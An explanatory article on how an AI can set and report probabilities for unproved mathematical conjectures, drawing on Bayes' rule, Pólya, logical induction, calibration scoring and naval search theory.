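# How an AI should set credences in mathematical claims it cannot yet prove

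## What a probability means when the answer is already fixed

A conjecture is a precise mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or disproved. A proof derives the claim from accepted axioms without gaps. A single counterexample, meaning a case in which the claim fails, is enough to disprove a claim about all numbers. A conjecture is already true or false, so chance plays no part. Mathematicians still regard some conjectures as almost certain and others as doubtful, and an AI that works on mathematics has to do the same. Its credence in a claim is its degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1.

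Leonhard Euler conjectured that every number of the form 8n + 3, with n at least 1, is the sum of a square and twice a prime. For example, 11 = 1² + 2·5, 19 = 3² + 2·5 and 27 = 1² + 2·13. Suppose an AI spends a day looking for a proof and testing successive values of n, and finds neither a proof nor a counterexample. If the user then asks how likely the conjecture is to be true, "unknown" would be accurate but would leave out whatever the AI learned.

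A credence strictly between 0 and 1 can be right even when the answer is already fixed. Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, compares this to a tossed coin covered by somebody's hand. The coin already shows heads or tails, but one half is still the right probability for anyone who has not looked. Gowers also takes five consecutive digits from the middle of 2¹²⁰⁰, adds the number they form to 1,000,000, and asks whether the result is prime. About 7% of the numbers between 1,000,000 and 1,100,000 are prime, so 7% is a reasonable credence until somebody does the calculation. Gowers did it and reported a prime, but 7% was still reasonable beforehand. That figure depends on the choice of digits being typical. The last five digits would have produced an even number, so the right credence would have been 0.

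A remaining worry is that the axioms may already entail the claim, in which case its probability given the axioms should be 1. Franklin (2020), in *Bayesian perspectives on mathematical practice*, replies that there can be two logical connections between the same premises and conclusion, and a reasoner may know only the weaker one. Before the Greeks had deductive geometry, people who had measured many equilateral triangles had good inductive grounds to expect equal angles in the next one, and those grounds were still good after the proof was found. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, concludes that an account of mathematical belief must drop logical omniscience, standard probability theory's assumption that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs.

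### Bayes' rule in odds form

New evidence changes a credence by Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.6 amounts to odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how probable that evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. The rule is then one multiplication:

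odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.6 in a conjecture, notices that the conjecture implies a certain identity, and confirms that the identity holds. If the conjecture is true, the identity had to hold, so the probability of this result is 1. If the AI judges that the identity would have held with probability 0.25 if the conjecture were false, the likelihood ratio is 1/0.25 = 4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 6, and the credence rises from 0.6 to 6/7, or about 0.86.

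The same rule applies to the day the AI spent on Euler's conjecture without finding anything. The AI should compare how probable that failure was if the conjecture is true with how probable it was if the conjecture is false. If the two probabilities are equal, the failure is not evidence for or against the conjecture, however hard the AI worked.

### Truth, provability and success within a budget

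A user who asks "how likely is it?" may want any of three probabilities: that the claim is true, that somebody could in principle prove it from given axioms, or that this AI will settle it, one way or the other, with the time and computing power at hand. For Euler's conjecture, an AI might reasonably put truth at 0.95, provability from the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) at 0.90, and settlement by tomorrow evening at 0.02. These figures are invented, but provability cannot be more probable than truth as long as the axioms prove only true things. That limit doesn't apply to settlement, because a disproof also counts.

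The probability that a claim is true can differ greatly from the probability of proving it soon. Franklin describes Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, as a claim that mathematicians strongly believe but hardly expect to see proved soon. Franklin also observes that a mathematician who applies for a grant has to argue that a result can be proved with the resources the grant would supply, not just that it can be proved in principle. An AI that has tried and failed to prove a claim for a day has learned a good deal about its chance of success tomorrow. If it reports that discouragement as doubt about the claim, it confuses the two probabilities.

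### Undecidable claims

The gap between 0.95 and 0.90 is the probability that the claim is true and the axioms are too weak to prove it. A claim is undecidable in a given system of axioms if the system can neither prove nor disprove it. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem guarantees that every consistent system with a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some claims undecidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* stresses that undecidability is always relative to the system, because an unprovable claim becomes provable if it is added as an axiom, though adding it gives no reason to believe it. In a separate sense, "undecidable" describes a whole class of questions that no single mechanical method can answer.

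If Euler's conjecture is undecidable, it must be true. The conjecture has the form "every number has this checkable property". For any n, a computer can check the property by subtracting each square below 8n + 3 from 8n + 3 and testing whether half the remainder is prime. A program could test n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and halt at the first failure. (*Floating in Platonic heaven*, a post on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, has a program of this kind for Goldbach's conjecture.) If the conjecture is false, the program halts after finitely many steps, and the record of its run is a disproof that can be carried out even from very weak axioms of arithmetic. Any false claim of this form can therefore be disproved, so an undecidable claim of this form must be true.

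The Irish Times' *Goldbach's conjecture* makes this argument and adds that the conjecture's age is the only ground anyone has for suspecting that it is unprovable. Kanovei (1998), in *Goldbach's Conjecture*, gives the exact version, which is that ZFC proves the conjecture is true if Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, does not refute it. So a proof in ZFC that the conjecture is undecidable in Peano arithmetic would also prove the conjecture. For an AI, the suspicion that such a claim might be undecidable is a reason to lower its credence that the claim is provable, but not its credence that the claim is true.

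Many famous claims have the checkable form, though some less obviously than Euler's. Lipton (2009), in *Arithmetic Hierarchy and P=NP*, lists Fermat's Last Theorem, the four colour theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. The last is an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of the primes. These zeros are complex numbers, so it isn't obvious how to check the hypothesis directly, one whole number at a time. But Jeffrey Lagarias proved that the hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality about whole numbers: for every n ≥ 1, the sum of the divisors of n is at most H + exp(H)·log(H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n.

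If the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many primes p have p + 2 prime as well, were undecidable, its truth would still be open. In its natural form, the conjecture says that beyond every number there is another such pair. If it is false, there is a last pair, but no finite search can show that a pair is the last. An AI would therefore have to divide the probability it gives to "undecidable" between true and false. Lipton could place the claim that P ≠ NP (roughly, that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly) only in this more complicated class of statements, and asked whether anyone could place it in a simpler one.

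### What an AI needs the numbers for

The obvious use for a credence in an unproved claim is deciding how to spend research time. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on Fermat's Last Theorem, and Corfield remarks that he would hardly have done so without great faith that it was true. Most such decisions are far smaller. Gowers describes how a mathematician trying to prove that P implies Q looks for an intermediate statement R such that P implies R and R implies Q. There may be several candidates for R, and the mathematician must judge which to try first and when to abandon it. Whether a candidate is true is only part of that judgement. Gowers once spent a long time on a theorem about Banach spaces that turned out to be false, and some of the ideas from the attempt later solved other problems.

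An AI also has to decide which unproved claims to rely on. If an argument depends on four unproved lemmas, each with a credence of 0.9, the chance that all four hold is about 0.66 if they are independent, and could be as low as 0.6 if they are not. Similar arithmetic applies when a user submits a purported proof. A proof of a false claim is never correct, so the chance that an unknown author's proof is correct equals the chance that the claim is true, times the chance that such an author would get the proof right if it is. If both chances are 0.01, the product is one in ten thousand. Corfield uses this kind of reasoning to reconstruct why the French Academy refused to read the many memoirs it received on squaring the circle.

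An honest report to the user should include the AI's credence as well as its failure to find a proof. The user can build provisionally on a claim reported as "No proof after a day's work, credence 0.95", but if the AI says only "No proof found", the user has to guess whether it now doubts the claim.

### Pólya's patterns of plausible inference

*Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), by the mathematician George Pólya, is the classic study of how beliefs about unproven mathematical claims change. In his basic pattern, if A implies B, and B turns out to be true, A becomes more credible. *Is it plausible* (2023), an essay by the mathematician Barry Mazur, discusses Pólya's example, Euler's conjecture about 8n + 3.

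Euler's conjecture implies that every whole number is the sum of three triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on), a claim that does not involve primes. If 8n + 3 = a² + 2p, then a is odd, so a² leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. Hence 2p leaves remainder 2, and p leaves remainder 1 on division by 4. Every such prime is a sum of two squares, p = b² + c², which makes 2p = (b + c)² + (b − c)², a sum of two odd squares. Therefore 8n + 3 is a sum of three odd squares. Each odd square (2x + 1)² is eight times a triangular number, plus 1, so subtracting 3 from both sides and dividing by 8 leaves n as a sum of three triangular numbers. Pierre de Fermat had asserted this consequence, and Euler believed it before any proof had been published. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved it in 1796, and by Pólya's pattern Euler's conjecture deserved somewhat more credence afterwards.

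How much more depends on B. Pólya distinguished the cases in words, and Bayes' rule accounts for each of them.

| Relation | Discovery | Credence in A | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| A implies B | B is true, though improbable in itself | rises a great deal | B would rarely hold if A were false |
| A implies B | B is true, and was probable anyway | rises a little | the likelihood ratio is close to 1 |
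| B implies A | B is false | falls | one way for A to be true is gone |
| A excludes B | B is false | rises | one way for A to be false is gone |
| A resembles B | B is true | rises | both may follow from some wider truth |

If A implies B, learning that B is true gives a likelihood ratio for A of 1 divided by the probability of B if A is false. If the credence in A starts at 0.5, learning that B is true raises it to 0.98 when that probability is 2%, but only to 0.53 when it is 90%.

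Taken literally, the basic pattern has exceptions. In *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* (Bayesian Spectacles), Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau point out that trains running every 15 minutes are no evidence that today is Monday if they run that often all week. They wondered whether this ever happens in mathematics. It does. Euler's conjecture implies that 8n + 3 is always odd, which everyone knew already, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Franklin's version of the pattern therefore requires a non-trivial consequence. In a worse case, from Corfield, the evidence confirms a consequence but rules out the claim. Divisibility by 4 implies evenness, but someone who learns that an unknown number is either 2 or 6 learns both that it is even and that 4 does not divide it. The remedy is to update on everything learned, not just the part that matches the prediction.

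Pólya held that only the direction of a change in belief is impersonal, and that its size may differ between two equally expert people. One of his reasons was mistaken. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within about one degree of where Newton's theory placed it. Pólya estimated the chance of that at 1/180, even for a planet known to lie in the usual plane. He reasoned that Bayes' rule would then give an impossible probability above 1 unless scientists had previously given Newton's theory a probability below 1/180, which was absurd. The physicist Edwin Jaynes found the error, as Corfield recounts. Pólya had used 1/180 as the overall chance of the discovery, but it is the chance on a rival theory, that there is another planet somewhere in that plane. The overall chance was high for anyone who already trusted Newton's theory. A credence of 0.9 in Newton's theory against that rival is odds of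 9 to 1. The discovery multiplies those odds by 180, which gives 1,620 to 1, or a credence of 0.9994.

Jaynes's correction removes one objection to assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, but it doesn't determine what those probabilities should be. Franklin thinks logic fixes how strongly a given body of evidence supports a conclusion, but concedes that nobody can calculate that degree of support in typical mathematical cases. An AI that puts the chance of B without A at 0.25 is making a judgement, and another system might assign 0.5.

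### Calibration and the Brier score

What can discipline such judgements is a record of how they turn out. A reasoner is well calibrated if its stated probabilities agree with frequencies, so that of the claims it gives 70%, about 70% prove true. Calibration alone is a weak demand, since a reasoner that knows half the claims in a list are true can give every one of them 50% and be perfectly calibrated. The Brier score also rewards telling true claims from false ones. It is the average of (credence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and lower is better:

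- credence 0.9, claim true: (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01
- credence 0.7, claim false: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49

The average here is 0.25, which is what a reasoner earns by saying 0.5 every time.

In 2023 Gowers, writing "very much as a non-expert", gave the Riemann hypothesis at least a 90% chance of being true. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a credence of 0.9 or more scores at most 0.01 if the claim is true and at least 0.81 if it is false, so being wrong at that confidence worsens the score much more than being right improves it.

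A reasoner cannot improve its expected Brier score by reporting a credence it does not hold. If its credence is p and it reports r, its expected score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². This equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest, and therefore best, when r = p. An AI that reports 0.6 to sound cautious when its credence is 0.95 raises its expected score on that claim by 0.35², or about 0.12.

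## Probabilities for a reasoner that cannot see every consequence

Bayes' rule follows from the axioms of probability. Taken literally, those axioms rule out a credence of 0.95 in Euler's conjecture if the conjecture has a proof, even one that nobody has found. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the axioms in a form that suits mathematical claims:

- A claim that is true by logic alone has probability 1.
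- Equivalent claims have equal probabilities.
- The probability of A is the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A and not B".

Credences that obey these rules are called coherent. If A implies B, then A is equivalent to "A and B", so the two have the same probability. By the third rule, the probability of B is the probability of "A and B" plus an amount that cannot be negative, so B is at least as probable as A. An AI with a credence of 1 in the axioms of arithmetic must therefore have a credence of 1 in every theorem that follows from them, however long its shortest proof is. Coherence still constrains an AI that doubts the axioms. Corfield points out that a credence of 0.5 in the consistency of ZFC would require a credence of at least 0.5 in every provable claim of the same logical complexity as Fermat's Last Theorem.

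So coherence requires logical omniscience, which undermines even the simplest use of Bayes' rule on a conjecture. The AI that confirmed an identity implied by its conjecture raised its credence in the conjecture from 0.6 to 0.86. A coherent reasoner would have given the identity probability 1 from the start and learned nothing from the check. If the conjecture was provable, a coherent reasoner would also have given its negation probability 0, yet the AI's update used the probability of the identity conditional on that negation.

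A coherent reasoner that is certain of the axioms can be uncertain only about undecidable claims. By a theorem that Yuan attributes to the logician Haim Gaifman, its credences amount to a probability distribution over models, the mathematical structures in which the axioms hold. Theorems hold in every model, so they get credence 1, and refutable claims hold in none, so they get 0, but undecidable claims hold in some models and fail in others, so they can get a credence in between. Euler's conjecture must be true if it is undecidable, so, oddly, a coherent reasoner could be uncertain about it only if it were true.

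The usual defence of coherence is the Dutch book argument, which treats a credence as a price at which the reasoner will buy or sell a bet. Suppose an AI gives 0.6 to "91 is prime" and 0.6 to "7 × 13 = 91". A bookmaker sells it a bet on each claim that pays $1 if the claim is true. The AI pays $1.20 and collects at most $1, since the claims exclude each other. This certain loss seems to show that the AI is irrational. But a bookmaker who had computed the trillionth digit of pi could win just as surely from anyone who had not. Corfield replies that losing to someone who knows more does not prove that a reasoner is irrational, whether the bet is on mathematics or an election.

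*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) discusses a related complaint that the statistician Leonard Savage made in 1967. To comply fully with the theory, a person who had to bet on a remote digit of pi would need to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking, and suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox.

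### Good, Hacking, Garber and Gaifman

The British statistician I. J. Good recognized in 1950 that coherence requires omniscience. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) credits Good with the idea of a weaker coherence for limited reasoners, who can always learn more by thinking for longer. On this view, a credence may change without any new observation. For example, a reasoner might start with 10% credence that the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is 7 and end near 0% or 100% after a long enough computation.

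Good also proposed a method for keeping the ordinary axioms, and Seidenfeld and colleagues work through an example. A statistician knows π only as far as 3.14159 and wants the next digit. An assistant, whom Good called the Statistician's Stooge, draws random points in a circle and reports how many fall inside a certain region, without revealing that the region is an inscribed square. The true proportion is 2/π, but the statistician doesn't know that and can treat it as an unknown quantity with a uniform prior. In the example, the Stooge draws 10¹⁶ points, and a proportion of 0.63661977236 falls inside. The statistician's probability is then above 0.999 that the true value lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge, who knows how the proportion relates to π, translates this into a probability of at least 0.999 that the sixth decimal is 2. The method works only because the Stooge conceals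 a relevant fact, so it breaks the rule of updating on everything learned. Seidenfeld and colleagues also ask how the statistician would find a suitable substitute quantity.

The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed a more direct repair in 1967. His rule requires the credence in B to be at least as high as the credence in A only once the reasoner knows that A implies B. Hacking used "knows" strictly, so somebody can know p, know that p implies q, and know the rule for combining them, yet not know q because they have never drawn the inference. An AI with credences of 0.7 in A and 0.5 in B therefore does nothing wrong until it learns that A implies B. It must then raise its credence in B, lower its credence in A, or do both, and the rule does not determine which.

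As Corfield recounts, Hacking added a second principle, that a reasoner should maximise expected utility, including when it decides whether to think further. Free information can only help, so an AI that can test whether 91 is prime in a microsecond should do so before betting on it. The principle also answers Savage's problem, at least in outline, because a bettor may leave a digit uncomputed when computing it costs more than the prize.

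In 1983 the philosopher Daniel Garber proposed keeping the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not" but treating "theory T implies evidence e" as one more claim about which a reasoner could be unsure. He was working on the problem of old evidence, which is that under Bayes' rule a fact that already has probability 1 cannot support any theory. Yet astronomers had long known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit when general relativity explained it, and they counted it as strong support for the theory. On Garber's account, the discovery that the theory implied the anomaly raised their credence.

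Corfield gives a mathematical example in a comment on Yuan's post. Someone has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a truncated cone and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring when the height is zero. The person already knew the area of the ring, but hadn't noticed that the formula agrees with it. If the probability that the formula is wrong and still passes this test is 0.1, their credence in the formula rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83.

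Gaifman went further in 2004 and restricted the rules of inference themselves, so that equivalent claims do not automatically share a probability.

These repairs permit doubt about a theorem but give little guidance on how much. As an example, Garrabrant and colleagues describe being tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on gaps between primes. Zhang's theorem does not imply the conjecture, and a rule about known implications cannot determine how much to raise that credence.

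### A market in mathematical claims

In their theory of logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues keep the Dutch book idea but limit the bookmaker's computing power. They describe the reasoner's credences as prices in a market that runs day after day.

1. A theorem prover adds to a growing list of proved claims. On day n, for example, the list might contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters.
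2. The reasoner posts a price for a share in each claim. A share is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 75 cents expresses a credence of 0.75.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader's orders may depend on all prices up to and including today's. It is efficiently computable if the time it needs to work out its strategy on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.
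4. Each trader's holdings have a value under every assignment of "true" and "false" that is still open. An assignment is open if it obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every claim on the list true.

A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings can rise without limit but never falls below some fixed floor, on any day and under any open assignment. The logical induction criterion is that no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. A reasoner whose prices meet this criterion is called a logical inductor.

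Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 100, the trader has risked less than $50 by then, and every later purchase brings a guaranteed profit of 50 cents. These prices fail the criterion. Prices that ignore a relation between two claims also fail, even if nobody can ever settle either claim. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" without proving A or B separately. A trader who buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents has spent $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, the shares are worth at least $10 under every open assignment. If the prices don't change, the trader can repeat the purchase indefinitely.

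Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, which prevents a paradox that can arise when a claim refers to its own price. Suppose a claim is true exactly if its price today is below 50 cents. Traders should buy it below 50 cents, where it is worth $1, and sell it at 50 cents or above, where it is worthless. If a trader could switch abruptly from buying to selling, there might be no price at which it would do neither. Continuity ensures that there is always such a price in between.

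The proof that logical inductors exist gives an algorithm for building one. The algorithm works from a list of programs that includes every efficiently computable trader, and adds one more of them to the market each day. It caps each trader's possible losses with a budget and adds their orders together, giving less and less weight to traders further down the list. It then searches for prices at which this combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, however the claims turn out. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The combined trader's total gain cannot exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1, so it does not exploit the market. If any single trader did, the combined trader would too, because it makes a fixed fraction of that trader's trades and its losses on all the others are bounded. So no efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

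### A distant digit of pi

Yuan observes that most people would give each possible value of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random and, when Yuan wrote, nobody had proved that pi's digits are evenly distributed. Logical induction gives a reason for the 1/10. Take a sequence of positions in pi that grows so fast that on day n the reasoner can write down the claim "the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7" but cannot compute the digit in time. Suppose one in ten of the digits at these positions is a 7.

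If the price of these claims stays at 15 cents, a trader can sell one share in each of 1,000 claims, taking in $150 and eventually paying out about $100. It keeps its possible losses bounded by waiting for earlier digits to be computed before it sells many more shares. If the price stays at 5 cents, the trader can buy instead, paying $50 and eventually collecting about $100. The trader can repeat either strategy forever, so neither price can last in a market that meets the criterion, and the price must approach 10 cents. When the theorem prover reaches a digit, the price of that claim moves to $0 or $1.

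The theorem applies only if the digits look random under every efficient method of picking out a subsequence, including methods that use the market's own prices. If some efficient method could identify positions where 7s were more common, traders would use it and the prices would come to reflect the pattern. The digits are fixed, so they are random only relative to the reasoner's computing power.

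The same kind of argument shows that a logical inductor can become confident in claims before they are proved. Suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms prove this only for one input at a time, by running the program. A trader could buy shares in "the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2" whenever they were cheap, wait for the run to finish, and collect $1 per share. A logical inductor's price for the nth claim on day n must therefore approach $1, even if the run won't finish until long after day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

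### Guarantees in the limit and at a finite time

All of these results concern what happens eventually.

| Subject | Guaranteed in the long run | Not guaranteed on a given day |
|---|---|---|
| A provable claim | its credence tends to 1 | that its credence is above 0.5 |
| A claim the axioms can neither prove nor disprove | its credence settles strictly between 0 and 1 | that its credence is not 0 or 1 |
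| Three claims of which exactly one is true | their credences come to add up to 1 | that they add up to 1 today |
| Claims given about 80% | about 80% prove true, if that frequency settles down | that today's 80% is reliable |

The guarantees in the right-hand column are weak. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor remains one even if someone changes its prices on finitely many days, for instance by setting every price to zero on day 23. The theorems also give no date by which the prices become good. So an AI that knew its credences came from a logical inductor would still have no assurance that its credence in Euler's conjecture today was a good one.

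If Euler's conjecture is true but undecidable in Peano arithmetic, a logical inductor working from those axioms would confirm one case after another forever, but its credence in the conjecture would still settle below 1. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable method that is coherent in the limit can guarantee that its credence in "every number has this property" approaches certainty as the confirmed cases come to include every number.

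*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that no formula of arithmetic can define the probabilities in a 1982 framework by Gaifman and Marc Snir, which gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1. Such a formula would also define arithmetical truth, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. If the framework requires probability 1 only for what the axioms prove, the probabilities become definable, but still no program can compute them. A logical inductor is consistent with this result because, although its prices on each day are computable, the credences they approach are not.

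The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It finds each day's prices by trying one list after another and checking each against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the claims in the traders' orders. Thirty claims have more than a billion assignments, and the number doubles with each further claim. Users also can't direct the algorithm towards a chosen conjecture, because it has no procedure for selecting which claims to work on. Garrabrant and colleagues call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

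In the discussion under Yuan's post, Corfield asked whether the theory did much to explain how mathematicians form reasoned degrees of belief, which often depend on analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the theory's inventors, replied that if mathematicians' creative leaps follow some efficient procedure, a trader could presumably use it, and the prices would have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgements. The reply is sound, but it doesn't help anyone who hasn't yet found such a procedure, including an AI that needs a credence today.

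### Objections from Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, and from Shalizi

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that, among the repairs that weaken the axioms, rules like Garber's and Gaifman's are still too strict, because an actual reasoner's limits need not match any tidy list of permitted inferences. They exempt Hacking from this objection, but ask what still distinguishes coherent from incoherent credences if the reasoner's own knowledge sets the standard. They also object that none of the proposals includes a theory of how to make decisions with the weakened probabilities.

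Logical induction largely answers the first complaint, since it tests credences by whether an efficient trader can exploit them and needs no list of permitted inferences. It doesn't answer the second. Garrabrant and colleagues say that theirs is not a decision-making algorithm, and Hacking's appeal to expected utility is only the beginning of one.

Seidenfeld and colleagues themselves give the most useful reply, which is to measure how incoherent a reasoner is. For a single claim with a fixed answer, one of their measures is the distance between the credence and the truth value, so a credence of 0.9 in a theorem is incoherent to degree 0.1. They then ask how a reasoner who is already incoherent should set further credences without becoming more incoherent.

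Suppose an AI gives credences of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to a program's output being 0, 1 or 2, and these are the only possibilities. The credences add up to 0.9, so a bookmaker can profit from them. The AI must now price a bet on 2 against 0 that is cancelled if the output is 1. Bayes' rule suggests 0.4/(0.2 + 0.4), or about 0.67. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that any price between the following two limits avoids increasing the AI's guaranteed rate of loss:

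- lower limit: 0.3 × 0.67 + 0.4 = 0.6
- upper limit: 0.6 + (1 − 0.9) = 0.7

The Bayesian price lies between them. They also prove that a reasoner who starts from an incoherent prior and applies Bayes' rule to a long series of suitable data will almost surely converge on the truth, and that one measure of its incoherence will shrink to zero. This result matters more to an AI than the existence of a logical inductor, because it gives the AI a reason to keep using Bayes' rule even though its credences are certainly incoherent.

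The statistician Cosma Shalizi objects to assigning probabilities to mathematical claims. In *Bayesianism in Math*, Shalizi (2021) argues that probability theory needs a set of possible worlds, which for mathematics would have to be models of the axioms. If the axioms settle a conjecture, it is true in all the worlds or false in all of them, and "there is nothing for a Bayesian to learn". If they don't settle it, its probability can lie between 0 and 1, but proving new theorems can't change that probability, because theorems already have probability 1 and conditioning on them has no effect. Shalizi adds that Corfield drops logical omniscience without explaining what formalism should replace the standard one.

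This is correct as a description of standard probability theory. The best reply is to allow worlds that are impossible but not yet known to be. On any given day in logical induction, the truth assignments still open include many that contradict theorems nobody has yet proved. Each new proof eliminates some of them, so the reasoner has something to learn. The drawback is that the prices on a given day need not be probabilities in the standard sense, and only their limits must be. Shalizi drafted most of the essay in 2013, three years before Garrabrant and colleagues supplied a formalism of the kind Corfield had left out.

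Another of Shalizi's objections is harder to answer. To update on a known result, a Bayesian must say how probable that result would have been if the conjecture were false, and Shalizi thinks having to make up this number is a crippling problem. Logical induction offers no practical way to compute it, so the 0.25 that the AI used for its identity is still a judgement.

### What a practical AI can keep

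An AI system that reports probabilities for mathematical claims departs from the standard axioms of probability. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), which analyses an idealised AI predictor, acknowledges this. When the predictor gives a probability strictly between 0 and 1 to a statement it could in principle deduce, the number reflects its limited computing resources. This probability differs from the success rates by which developers usually judge theorem-proving systems. *On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) notes that benchmarks score these systems by the share of statements they prove within a fixed number of attempts. That share estimates the chance that a system will prove a statement within that limit, rather than the chance that the statement is true.

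Hacking's two principles apply to an AI almost unchanged. Before it states a credence, the AI should do any computation whose answer is worth more than the time and computing power it takes. It should also keep its credences consistent with every implication it knows. Suppose it gives 0.8 to a lemma and 0.7 to a theorem that it knows follows from the lemma. A bookmaker can sell it a share in the lemma for 80 cents and buy from it a share in the theorem for 70 cents. The AI then loses at least 10 cents, because whenever it collects on the lemma, it must pay out the same amount on the theorem. A program can search a list of credences and known implications for such combinations, and researchers have begun to run similar coherence tests on language models.

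When a check of this kind finds a fault, at least one credence is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Passing the check is also weak evidence that the credences are accurate, because credences of 0.1 in the lemma and 0.2 in the theorem would pass, and so would 0.8 and 0.9. The AI has to get its starting values from another source, such as estimators that treat facts as independent until an argument connects them.

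The trader is also worth keeping. Nobody can run every efficient trader against an AI, but anyone can write down a few simple betting rules in advance and try them on claims that have since been settled. Suppose the AI gave a credence of 0.8 to each of 200 unrelated claims, and 130 of them proved true. A rule of selling one share in each claim at the AI's price, with each share paying $1 if the claim is true, would have taken in $160 and paid out $130. If the credences had been right, about 160 of the claims would have proved true, give or take 6, and a profit of $30 would have been very unlikely. A rule can also be limited to one type of claim, such as those about primes or those the AI tried and failed to prove. If selling shares only in claims the AI failed to prove makes a steady profit, the AI is too confident in those claims. If buying them does, the AI has lowered its credences too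 much after failing to prove them.

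## How search theory learns from an unsuccessful search

Search theory is the branch of applied mathematics used to calculate how far an unsuccessful attempt should lower a credence. It is usually applied to searches for sunken ships and crashed aircraft. The position of a wreck is already fixed, as is the answer to a conjecture.

The theory began in the Second World War, when the US Navy wanted better ways to find hostile submarines. Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, traces it to Bernard Koopman and others in the Navy's Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group. By the spring of 1942 the group had established basic measures such as the sweep rate, the area a searcher covers in an hour. The mathematician Lawrence Stone later treated the subject rigorously in *Theory of Optimal Search* (1975). According to INFORMS's *Search Theory* (2017), a profile of Stone, Koopman objected to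 subjective probabilities, which rest on judgement rather than observed frequencies. Stone found the theory hard to apply without them, since a particular submarine sinks only once.

Stone learned this in the search for the American nuclear submarine Scorpion, which sank in the Atlantic in May 1968. *Operations analysis during the underwater search for Scorpion* (Richardson and Stone, 1971) describes how analysts weighted nine scenarios for the loss by credibility, then ran random simulations of them to produce a probability map. Stone spent seven weeks on the search ship near the Azores with a slide rule, a handbook of mathematical tables and a desktop calculator. The sonar was poor, and the only sensor that worked well was a short-range camera. In October the searchers found the wreck within 260 yards of the most probable cell on the original map.

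So the map was good, but a search with these sensors could pass over the wreck without finding it. Throughout the operation, analysts estimated the detection probability for each place, which is the chance that the search so far would have found the wreck if it lay there. They used these estimates to redraw the map after each failure.

### The update rule

Suppose the wreck lies in a certain cell of the map with probability p, and a search of that cell has detection probability d. The search finds nothing. This can happen in two ways:

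- The wreck is in the cell and the search misses it, with probability p(1 − d).
- The wreck is somewhere else, with probability 1 − p.

The two probabilities add up to 1 − pd. The new probability that the wreck is in the cell is the first divided by this total:

p' = p(1 − d)/(1 − pd)

Every other cell's probability rises, because it too is divided by 1 − pd. This is Bayes' rule, which is simpler in odds form. An empty result has probability 1 − d if the wreck is in the searched cell and 1 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 1 − d. A search with a detection probability of 0.8 therefore cuts the odds that the wreck is in that cell to a fifth.

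Suppose the missing object is in one of three cells, A, B or C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Searchers check A first, with a detection probability of 0.8, and then B, with a detection probability of 0.5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any search | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| After the search of A fails | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| After the search of B fails too | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

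For the first update, pd is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Cell A drops to 0.5 × 0.2/0.6, or 0.17, while B rises to 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and C to 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. The second update applies the same calculation to the new figures. A becomes more probable, although nobody has searched it again, because B has become less probable. Searching B before A would give the same final row.

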